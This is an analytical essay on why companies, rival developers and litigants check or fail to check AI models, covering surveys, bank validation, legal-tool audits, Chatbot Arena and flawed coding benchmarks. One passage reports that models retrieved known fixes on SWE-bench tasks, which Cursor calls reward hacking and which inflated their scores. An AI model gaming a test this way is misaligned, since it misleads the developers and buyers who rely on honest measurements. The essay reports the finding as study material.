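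With the common event, the answer depends on whether the wage effect or the benefit of reducing the common risk is larger. In Pinter's numerical illustration, the event destroys half of all income and the benefit of reducing the risk is about four times the wage effect, so the owners verify too little. Nobody has measured the real risk. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied an annual chance of 0.1 to 1.3 per cent, but he presents the exercise as exploratory.

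His result about how firms divide their money is firmer. If owners together moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification, starting from the split they chose on their own, people would be better off, even where extra verification alone would not help. Agents would divert less, the common event would become less likely, and useful output would not fall.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The firms are identical, and each is so small that it takes wages and the common risk as given. The supply of workers is fixed. Higher risk encourages agents to divert more, which raises the risk again, and Pinter assumes this feedback is weak enough to die away. Each owner also checks only its own agent.

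This last assumption rules out the main benefit of checking a shared model. Pinter's owners learn nothing that another firm could use, and their tests lead to no repairs in anyone else's AI. In the bank example, the third batch saves the small users 750,000 dollars that the bank does not count. The bank's three batches would be too many only if some hidden cost to others, like the rise in wages, exceeded 775,000 dollars, the third batch's total savings minus its price.

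## Do large companies check the AI they buy?

A large company that relies on a shared model resembles the large member in Olson's theory, because it could lose far more from the model's errors than any individual user could. If the theory is right, larger companies should check more than smaller ones. Consultancies have surveyed companies about how they control AI, but few of their questions are about testing.

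### What the surveys found

The consultancy McKinsey runs one of the largest surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers that 1,719 people in 97 countries gave in May and June. About 36 per cent of them worked for organisations with revenues above 1 billion dollars. McKinsey asked whether the organisation had "determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". A company can decide this without anyone doing the checking. Of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 72 per cent were executives or senior managers, who are more likely to know the policy than whether staff follow it.

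An earlier McKinsey report, from March 2025, came closer to measuring what companies do. It drew on a July 2024 survey of 1,491 people. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27 per cent said that employees reviewed all of its output before using it. A similar share said that employees checked a fifth of the output or less.

Surveys rarely cover testing before purchase. In its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, the World Economic Forum reported that 64 per cent of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. A security assessment might reveal that a tool leaks data, but would not show how often its answers are wrong.

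Survey figures on errors after deployment vary with the question asked. McKinsey (2025) surveyed 1,993 people in June and July 2025, and nearly a third reported harm to their organisations from inaccurate AI. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, a survey of about 500 organisations, only about 8 per cent reported an AI-related incident, although 74 per cent of respondents called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk. The figure may be lower because respondents don't count ordinary mistakes as incidents. They worked on AI governance, risk or investment, so some were reporting on their own work. A company that rarely checks its AI will find few errors, so a low figure doesn't show that the AI is reliable.

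Workers report errors more often. In a survey of American adults described by HR Dive, 37 per cent said that workplace AI was right without fixes most of the time, and 45 per cent said it was right only sometimes. The survey comes from Connext Global, which sells outsourced staffing and so benefits if employers believe that AI needs supervision.

Breakdowns by company size mostly cover adoption. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with revenues of at least 1 billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, against 22 per cent at smaller ones. The March 2025 report also compared risk management, and found that larger organisations were much more likely than smaller ones to be managing cybersecurity and privacy risks, but no more likely to be addressing inaccuracy.

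The theory doesn't predict that a firm's size will affect every kind of check, so this result may not contradict it. Suppose checking a summary takes 5 dollars of a lawyer's time and prevents 10 dollars of losses on average. Checking is then worthwhile for a firm with 100 summaries and for one with 50,000. A test of the model's general behaviour, however, costs the same no matter how often the firm uses the model. If the test costs 100,000 dollars and also prevents 10 dollars of losses per summary, it is worthwhile only for the larger firm, where it prevents 500,000 dollars of losses, compared with 1,000 at the smaller one. Size should therefore matter most for tests of the model, which these surveys hardly cover.

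### Model validation in banks

Banks were checking models long before generative AI. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how much money to hold against losses and which payments look suspicious. In 2011 two supervisors of American banks, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on managing the risk that such models are wrong. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises.

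The central requirement is validation. Suppose a model predicts that 3 per cent of a group of borrowers will default. Validators first check whether its method and data suit those borrowers, which the guidance calls conceptual soundness. Later they compare the forecast with the actual default rate, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. If 5 per cent defaulted, the bank has to find out why. The bank also monitors the model for as long as it is in use, because borrowers and economic conditions change.

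The people who test a model should be able to get it changed. The consultancy Ankura says they should be objective and have enough expertise, independence and standing to influence outcomes, and that banks with few staff may need to hire outsiders. According to a summary by iason, a risk consultancy, a bank should document its models and keep a complete inventory of them. Its internal auditors should judge whether the whole system works, without repeating the testers' work. A bank that buys a model from a vendor remains responsible for validating it, even if the vendor keeps parts of it secret.

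The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. The 2011 guidance had no such exclusion. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* points out that the footnote excluding them also says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. A commentary in American Banker objected that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, and *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described the request as planned on 9 July. It also reported that banks were searching for credible ways to validate and test such systems.

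Validation suits credit models because their forecasts can be checked against later events. A generative model that summarises a loan agreement makes no such forecast. A bank could still have experts check a sample of summaries, but it would have to decide what counts as an error.

Banks come closer than most companies to Olson's large member, since they pay for validation and lose money if their models are wrong. But supervisors have also pressed them to validate. That pressure is weaker now, since the OCC says it won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although KPMG notes that supervisors may still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. Supervisors expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so if large banks validate more than small ones, this could be partly because supervisors expect more of them.

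Validation can also duplicate work. If twenty banks buy the same vendor's credit model, each is responsible for validating it, and the guidance doesn't require them to pool their results. Some of this repetition is useful, because a model that works for mortgages in Ohio may fail for farm loans in Texas. But each bank also examines the same underlying method.

### Tests of legal AI tools

Law firms have a reason to check AI, since courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that an AI invented. Sellers of legal research tools have tried to reassure them. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and its rival Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on its own legal database.

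Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting more than 200 legal questions to the tools and checking the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support its claims. The tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of answers, and GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, in 43 per cent.

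The tools did better than a general model, but they still hallucinated by the researchers' definition. LexisNexis's claim might be true in a narrower sense if every link leads to a real case, even one that doesn't support the answer. The researchers also chose some difficult questions on purpose, such as ones with a false premise, so a lawyer's everyday questions might produce fewer errors.

Large law firms had paid for these tools, and some presumably tested them, but the published results came from a university. A firm that learns that a tool is unreliable can stop using it or tell its lawyers to read every case. If it also publishes the finding, most of the added benefit goes to rival firms, and it risks a dispute with the vendor, whose contract may forbid publication. Researchers, by contrast, earn professional credit only for results they publish, and Olson would call that credit a selective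 incentive. However, Thomson Reuters at first declined to let the university's researchers test its main research tool, and gave them access only after they had published results for another of its products.

Some law firms have since cooperated by supplying questions based on their own work to Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Its *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025) compared four vendors' tools with lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and extracting facts. The firms shared the work, like the members of an intermediate group. But the vendors chose whether to take part, and LexisNexis withdrew before publication, so a vendor that expects a bad result can avoid one. The tasks also included little of the case-law research that the Stanford team had tested.

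In October 2025, Vals AI published a second comparison, covering legal research. The company put 200 questions to three legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall. The lawyers made errors too, and scored 69 per cent. The comparison didn't include the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools, so it can't show whether they have improved since the Stanford test. Vals AI and the Stanford team also scored answers differently.

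### A large firm is itself a group

So far this section has treated a company as one member with one stake, but its employees do the checking, and each receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose an hour spent checking an AI-written report saves the company 1,000 dollars on average. If the employee who checks it can expect 1 per cent of that in higher pay or better prospects, she gains 10 dollars and would rather spend the hour on something else. The company has a large stake, but its employees may resemble a latent group. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adds that an employee who passes on unchecked AI work saves time but leaves colleagues, managers and clients to find the mistakes.

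Unlike a latent group, a company can pay or dismiss its members according to whether they contribute, but this works only if managers can see who checked. A reviewer's approval looks the same in the records whether she read the work for an hour or didn't open it. Banks reduce the problem by employing validators whose job is to find faults. In McKinsey's trust survey, organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6 on a four-level maturity scale, against 1.8 for those with no accountable function. This doesn't prove that appointing someone improves checking, since careful companies may both appoint someone and check more thoroughly.

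Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the employee's choice. A worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how much effort s, from 0 to 1, to spend on checking the AI's answer. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. When she uses the AI, the chance of a correct result is

p = a + (1 − a) × φ(s) × w

Here a is the chance that the AI is right, w is the chance that the worker is right when she does the task herself, and φ(s) is the chance that she notices an AI error. The worker gains b from a correct result, loses ℓ from a wrong one and bears the cost of her effort:

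worker's payoff = b × p − ℓ × (1 − p) − cost

The employer's payoff has the same form but larger stakes, and the employer bears only part of the worker's effort cost.

In the paper's illustrative example, the AI is right 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. The worker gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. Doing the task by hand costs this worker 4 and checking with full effort costs her 1, and the employer bears 30 per cent of these costs. Even with full effort, she catches only 29 per cent of the AI's errors.

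| | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does the task by hand | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| AI does it, no checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI does it, full checking | 2.75 | 6.4 |

The worker doesn't check the AI's output because checking takes more effort than it is worth to her. Most of the benefit goes to her employer, who would do best if she checked everything. She isn't lazy or mistaken about how good the AI is.

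Huang and colleagues consider paying workers to check when the employer can observe the checking. If the employer in this example paid 0.2 for full effort, and proportionally less for less, the worker would make about a sixth of the full effort. Full checking would require a reward of about 0.54 and leave the employer with 5.9, which is better than 4.9 but worse than the 6.3 it had before the AI arrived. A more reliable AI doesn't necessarily help, because workers who used to do the task well by hand may start delegating it without checking.

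These results depend on invented payoffs. The paper also fits the model to data on one clinician who diagnosed 38 patients with and without AI. She matched the experts' diagnoses in about 45 per cent of cases alone and 39 per cent with the AI, but spent about a third less time on each case when she used it. The difference in matches is only two patients, so the example illustrates how the model could fit real data but is not evidence that the model is right.

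### Twice the output and the same reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company where checking competed with an output target. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to software that a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect.

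The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because the company also had more developers, the total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review on average.

The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests in the early period there were about 310 later, so the number with no human review rose from roughly 11 to 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled. An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

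The company's software didn't obviously get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. When the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to receive human review. The researchers warn that these measures miss some defects, service failures and problems that make code harder to maintain. Some of the earlier reviews may also have been unnecessary, in which case the company saved time by dropping them. The company's target doesn't show whether they were needed, because it counted merged changes and not how carefully anyone reviewed them.

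One company's experience may not be typical, and this one gave developers unlimited AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the median gap between these and AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Among contributors classed as fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent before AI agents were in use, so the agents can't fully explain their low rate.

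### What large buyers test

Some large buyers pay for checking without waiting for anyone else, as Olson's large member does, but they mostly test the AI on their own tasks. A bank validates a credit model for its own borrowers, a law firm tries a tool on its own contracts, and a software company reviews its own code. These checks are of little use to the model's other users.

A company that finds a defect also may not need the developer to repair it. If it compares three models before buying, it can choose the best and say nothing about the faults of the other two. If the chosen model misreads one type of document, the company can give those documents to its staff. Like a repair made for only one customer, this protects the company but leaves the model's other users exposed to the defect.

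## Do rival developers expose one another's inflated claims?

A customer that finds a fault in a model can protect itself without telling anyone, but a rival developer has more reason to publicise the fault. If an exaggerated claim has won a model extra sales or a high place in a public ranking, competitors can regain some of that ground by showing that the claim is false.

Rival developers still face Olson's problem, because all of them gain when one exposes an inflated claim. Suppose an inflated claim diverts 10 million dollars of sales a year from a developer's competitors, and disproving it costs 1 million. A competitor that would recover 40 per cent of those sales gains 4 million dollars, so it would pay for the tests alone. If there were twenty equal competitors, each would recover 500,000 dollars and none would pay for the tests alone. The recovered sales are an exclusive good in Olson's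 sense, so a larger group is less likely to be privileged here, unlike in the bank's case.

### When interested parties bring out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional belief that competition between parties who want to sway a decision brings out all the relevant information. In its analysis, the decision-maker can verify the information the parties supply, so they can leave things out but cannot lie.

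Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary to bring out the relevant information if the decision-maker is sophisticated, knows which facts matter and understands what each party wants. Suppose a developer has tested its model, and buyers know only that the score is equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. If the developer says nothing, buyers might assume the average, 70. A developer with 80 or 90 would then publish. Buyers would realise that silence meant 50, 60 or 70, with an average of 60, so a developer with 70 would publish too. The same reasoning would lead a developer with 60 to publish, so buyers could safely treat silence as a score of 50.

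This reasoning fails if buyers don't know that the test took place, or don't ask why nobody published the result. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to help such buyers. Two developers might each publish only the tests where they lead, and an inexperienced buyer would learn nothing about the rest.

Competition helps inexperienced buyers if developers' interests are sufficiently opposed. When two developers compete for a customer who will certainly buy from one of them, any fact that hurts one helps the other, so one of them wants to reveal it. But developers also share an interest in people buying AI at all. Suppose two developers have 50 customers each. If only one model has a defect, and news of it would move 10 customers to the other developer, that developer gains by spreading the news. If both models have the defect, and the news would make 10 customers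 give up on AI, each developer would lose 5 customers, so neither will mention it.

The theory therefore gives rivals a reason to expose faults that set their models apart and to keep quiet about faults they share.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that developers and journalists follow closely. The company that runs the site, formerly LMArena and now Arena, uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and the chance that it beats model j is

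πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model twice as strong as its opponent should therefore win two votes out of three. The site converts these strengths into scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the site of favouring a few large developers. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian competitor of those developers, and the rest worked at universities or a non-profit institute. According to The Logic, Cohere's newest model ranked 19th on the site at the time. The paper disclosed that some of its authors had submitted models, and explained that they began the study after one of these seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than closed models.

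They analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, cast between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that developers were testing in secret, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta in the site's separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories. Some of these attributions may be mistaken, because a model can be wrong about who made it.

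### How the best of many tries inflates a score

A developer that tests several variants in private can release the one with the highest score and withdraw the others. Even if all the variants are equally good, some will score higher because of the questions and voters they happen to get. If β̂₁ to β̂_N are the measured scores of N such variants, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

When luck affects the scores of two or more variants, the best score is higher on average than the score of any one variant picked in advance.

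Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the operator they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10. With errors of that size, the highest score among two identical copies would exceed the model's true score by about 6 points on average, the highest among ten by about 15 and the highest among 27 by about 20.

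Variants usually differ in quality too. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. The paper also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but it reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The gain should rise with the number of variants, so these figures can't both describe the same simulation.

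Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and that nothing in the site's data supported that assumption. It estimated that luck alone would add about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that even this would disappear as new votes came in. It also argued that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores didn't really differ. That is true, but a developer that keeps the higher of the two scores still gains four places in the ranking by luck.

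Arena's better argument is that any lasting gain comes from choosing a better variant, and that benchmarks exist to help developers do this. But the variant that wins votes may not be the one customers get. Before the paper came out, Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please human voters, and Arena later added the version Meta had released for download. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

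Willison was disappointed that the operator's first response to the paper avoided its central point, that a developer could test dozens of models, publish the best score and hide the rest. The operator had said that it published a score only for the model a developer released. But a developer could still look at the scores before choosing which model to release. Buyers see one score and not how many models were tested to get it, so they can't infer bad results from a developer's silence the way Milgrom and Roberts's sophisticated buyer does.

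### Extra data

Singh and colleagues also argued that large developers learned more from the site. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. Developers can see the questions that users put to their models, and many questions recur. About 7 per cent of the questions in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

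To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the site. They compared the copies with a Meta model of similar size on 500 questions from Arena users, with an OpenAI model as the judge. As a control, they also ran the copies on MMLU, an unrelated test of general knowledge.

| Share of training examples from the site | Wins against the Meta model | MMLU score |
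|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The site's data more than doubled the win rate but didn't improve general knowledge. Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so it could not show what would happen with human voters. The researchers had chosen those questions because results on them had closely matched the site's rankings, but a match across many models doesn't guarantee that one model's gain will carry over to human votes. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps with questions of this kind, but it doesn't show that any large developer used the data this way.

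Part of the dispute was about definitions. Arena complained that the paper gave open models about 9 per cent of the data, and said the correct figure was 40.9 per cent. The 9 per cent figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's.

### What changed on the site

Arena denied that its policy on private testing was secret or favoured large developers. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* had already said that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. Arena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the old policy was unclear on this point.

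By September 2025, LMArena was publishing a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had in effect stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site's published code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena also marked the score of any model it had tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people had voted on the released version. It had first promised to do this only for developers that tested more than ten models at once.

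Arena's April 2026 policy went further by giving public models roughly equal chances of appearing, with increases for new and leading ones, whereas the 2025 version had favoured models with high scores. But Arena still lets developers test several variants and shares the results only with them. The researchers had asked it to publish every variant's score and to set a public limit on the number of variants, perhaps three at a time, and it has done neither.

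Cohere's researchers had to spend months collecting data to win some changes that apply to every developer. None of the heaviest users of private testing brought the practice to public attention. Meta, Google and Amazon all tested more variants than most other developers, so each would have drawn attention to its own conduct by complaining about the others. Cohere, which says it had tested no private variants before it began the study, had less to lose by criticizing the practice.

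### A flawed coding test

Developers also compete on coding benchmarks, and in 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for two of them in turn. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in published software. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, OpenAI said that the test had become contaminated and recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Over eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent.

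In July, OpenAI audited the replacement, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

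The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details missing from the instructions, while others check too little and accept incomplete solutions. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3 per cent, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be broken ones that the model passed. OpenAI didn't recalculate any developer's score or accuse a rival of exaggeration. The audit affected every company that had used the benchmark to advertise its models, including OpenAI, which had told others to rely on it.

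The testing company Artificial Analysis lost confidence in the test before OpenAI did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, it had already dropped the test from its rankings after finding that some models copied known solutions from the software's records.

Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own AI model, measured how much this copying affected scores. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that an AI auditor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, and judged that 63 per cent of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. Cursor then reran the test with access to the fixes blocked. Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

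Some of the drop could come from losing legitimate help, since a programmer may reasonably look things up. An older version of Opus lost less than one point under the same conditions, which suggests the restrictions alone don't make the tasks much harder. It could also mean the older model rarely looked anything up.

Cursor's result is more credible because Cursor published a larger drop for its own model than for Anthropic's, which a company that wanted only to embarrass Anthropic would not have done. But Cursor has an interest in replacing the benchmark. Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench, which outsiders have to take on trust.

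Blocking access also narrowed the gap between rivals. On a related benchmark that covers several programming languages, Anthropic's best model scored 91 per cent in Cursor's ordinary runs and OpenAI's best scored 79. Under the stricter conditions they scored 82 and 75, which cut Anthropic's lead from 12 points to about 7. A buyer could have thought the larger lead worth paying for but not the smaller one.

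### Two scores for one model

A developer sometimes complains about a test of its own model. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember.

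ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages, as it does in its own products. With these changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

OpenAI had an interest in this finding. It investigated because the score looked too low for a model that had done well elsewhere, and a developer has less reason to investigate a score that makes its model look good. But anyone with access to the model could check the effect of the two settings.

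ARC Prize exposed an inflated claim in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claimed in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, that score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing memory. With the standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

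The memory features mattered more than how long the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning turned off on the harness with OpenAI's features, but only 62.7 per cent with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both. It regards the standard harness as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it.

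Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. Neither score is false, but the comparison on equal terms is 62.7 against 7.8. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake in its launch coverage, and pointed out that the correction came from the organisation that built the test, not from a competitor. Competitors had little reason to object to the method, because they can use it too. Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

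Developers also publish one another's scores, usually in tables that show their own model ahead. *Fortune* found that OpenAI had changed five figures in its announcement after publishing it, TNW reported. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8 per cent to 78, then settled at 83, while two other Anthropic scores went up. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on how the tester runs them. A developer's figure for a rival's model therefore deserves at least as much caution as the rival's own figure.

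### Claims that no benchmark covers

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. The model had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post.

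Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, publicly called the episode embarrassing. His comment spread the news, but the evidence came from Bloom, who had no competing model to sell. Bloom didn't need to run any tests because he knew what his own label meant. His correction showed that Weil had misdescribed what the model achieved, not that the model was poor, since searching old papers is a useful skill.

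### Complaints to an advertising body

American companies can challenge a competitor's advertising without going to court. The National Advertising Division, part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, hears complaints and decides whether the advertiser has enough evidence for its claims. Advertisers take part voluntarily, but the division can refer those who refuse to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive advertising.

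Much of the division's work is comparing the evidence for a claim with its wording. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026), a law firm newsletter, summarises a case in which the division concluded that a company's studies were not a good fit for its claims that its silk pillowcases prevent wrinkles and acne. The same approach would work for a developer's claim that a bar exam score proves its model can do a lawyer's job.

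However, two prominent cases about AI came from the division's own monitoring, not from competitors. In 2025 the division recommended that Apple change or drop advertising that called its Apple Intelligence features "available now", because some of them were not. It also told Microsoft that a survey in which users felt more productive did not prove that its Copilot assistant had made them so.

Rivals may not complain because doing so invites scrutiny of their own advertising. A developer that persuades the division to reject surveys as proof of productivity can no longer rely on such surveys itself. The complainant also pays legal fees, while the advertiser's other competitors can benefit without paying.

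### When developers test each other by agreement

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results. Each gave the other access with some safeguards relaxed, which outside testers rarely get. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more errors. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

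The agreement didn't stop either company from publishing unflattering findings about the other. But they tested how the models behaved, not whether the developers' advertised scores were true. They also chose which models to include, and their tests reflected their own priorities. For example, a company that regards a model's refusal to answer as caution will design a different test from one that regards it as a failure.

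The threat of withdrawal that holds Olson's intermediate groups together also gives each developer a reason to be lenient. A developer that publishes a damaging result about its partner can expect the partner to look harder for damaging results in return, or to end the access that made the tests possible.

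## What do lawsuits bring to light about AI models?

OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models with relaxed safeguards only because both companies agreed. Someone who sues a developer doesn't need its agreement, because a court can order the developer to hand over evidence.

In an American civil suit, the plaintiff files a complaint that describes a loss and blames the defendant for it. If the judge finds that the alleged facts would amount to a legal wrong, the case can proceed to discovery. Each side must then give the other documents and data relevant to the dispute, and its employees can be made to answer questions under oath. In a suit over an AI model, the plaintiff may obtain internal test results, staff messages and records of users' conversations. Both sides can hire experts to analyse this material or run their own tests, and each side's lawyers look for mistakes in the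 work of the other side's experts. If the case goes to trial, the experts testify in open court.

The New York Times has spent more than 28 million dollars fighting AI companies in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). A plaintiff may pay that much in the hope of winning more in damages, but nobody would pay it just to learn how a model behaves. Damages go only to those who sue, so they work like one of Olson's selective incentives, and the public learns about the model as a by-product.

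### Private and public reasons to sue

The economist Steven Shavell (1982), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit in a Costly Legal System*, showed why people may bring too many suits or too few. If p is the chance of winning, D the damages and c the plaintiff's legal costs, the plaintiff gains by suing when

p × D > c

Society gains from lawsuits when the harm they prevent exceeds the cost of the precautions they prompt plus everyone's legal costs. A plaintiff deciding whether to sue has no reason to count the defendant's costs, or the harm that the threat of suits prevents for other people.

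Suppose a model's error costs a company 50,000 dollars, and the law makes developers pay for any error. If a suit would cost each side 30,000 dollars and the company is sure to win, the company gains 20,000 dollars by suing. But if the developer could not have prevented the error, the two sides together spend 60,000 dollars to move 50,000 from the developer to the company.

In the opposite case, an error costs each of 20,000 users 300 dollars, and the developer could have prevented it for 1 million dollars. Together, the users lose 6 million dollars, but none will spend 5,000 on a lawyer to recover 300. A developer that expects no suits has no financial reason to fix the problem.

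Shavell was concerned with preventing harm. Lawsuits can also produce evidence about a shared model, which other users can act on whatever the verdict. Plaintiffs ignore this benefit. But discovery can burden people outside the case, such as users whose conversations the court orders a developer to keep.

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on millions of its articles without permission. It filed 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its journalism almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce them. Researchers already knew that language models could memorise parts of their training text, and the examples showed that a leading commercial model could do this with newspaper articles. They did not show how often ordinary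 users received such passages.

Lawsuits can bring to light records of real conversations with AI models. In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. That duty ended in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. No customer or rival could collect a sample that large alone, and a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations should appear in it about 20 times.

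The publishers still depend on OpenAI's account of its own systems. In July 2026 they asked the judge to penalise the company for withholding datasets and logs, and their lawyer accused it of misrepresenting for two years its ability to search them for copyrighted work. According to the Los Angeles Times, they said an employee's sworn testimony contradicted its earlier claims. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said it had limited access to protect users' privacy. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported that in August the company denied breaking the preservation order and opposed penalties that could stop it from using the 20 million conversations in its defence.

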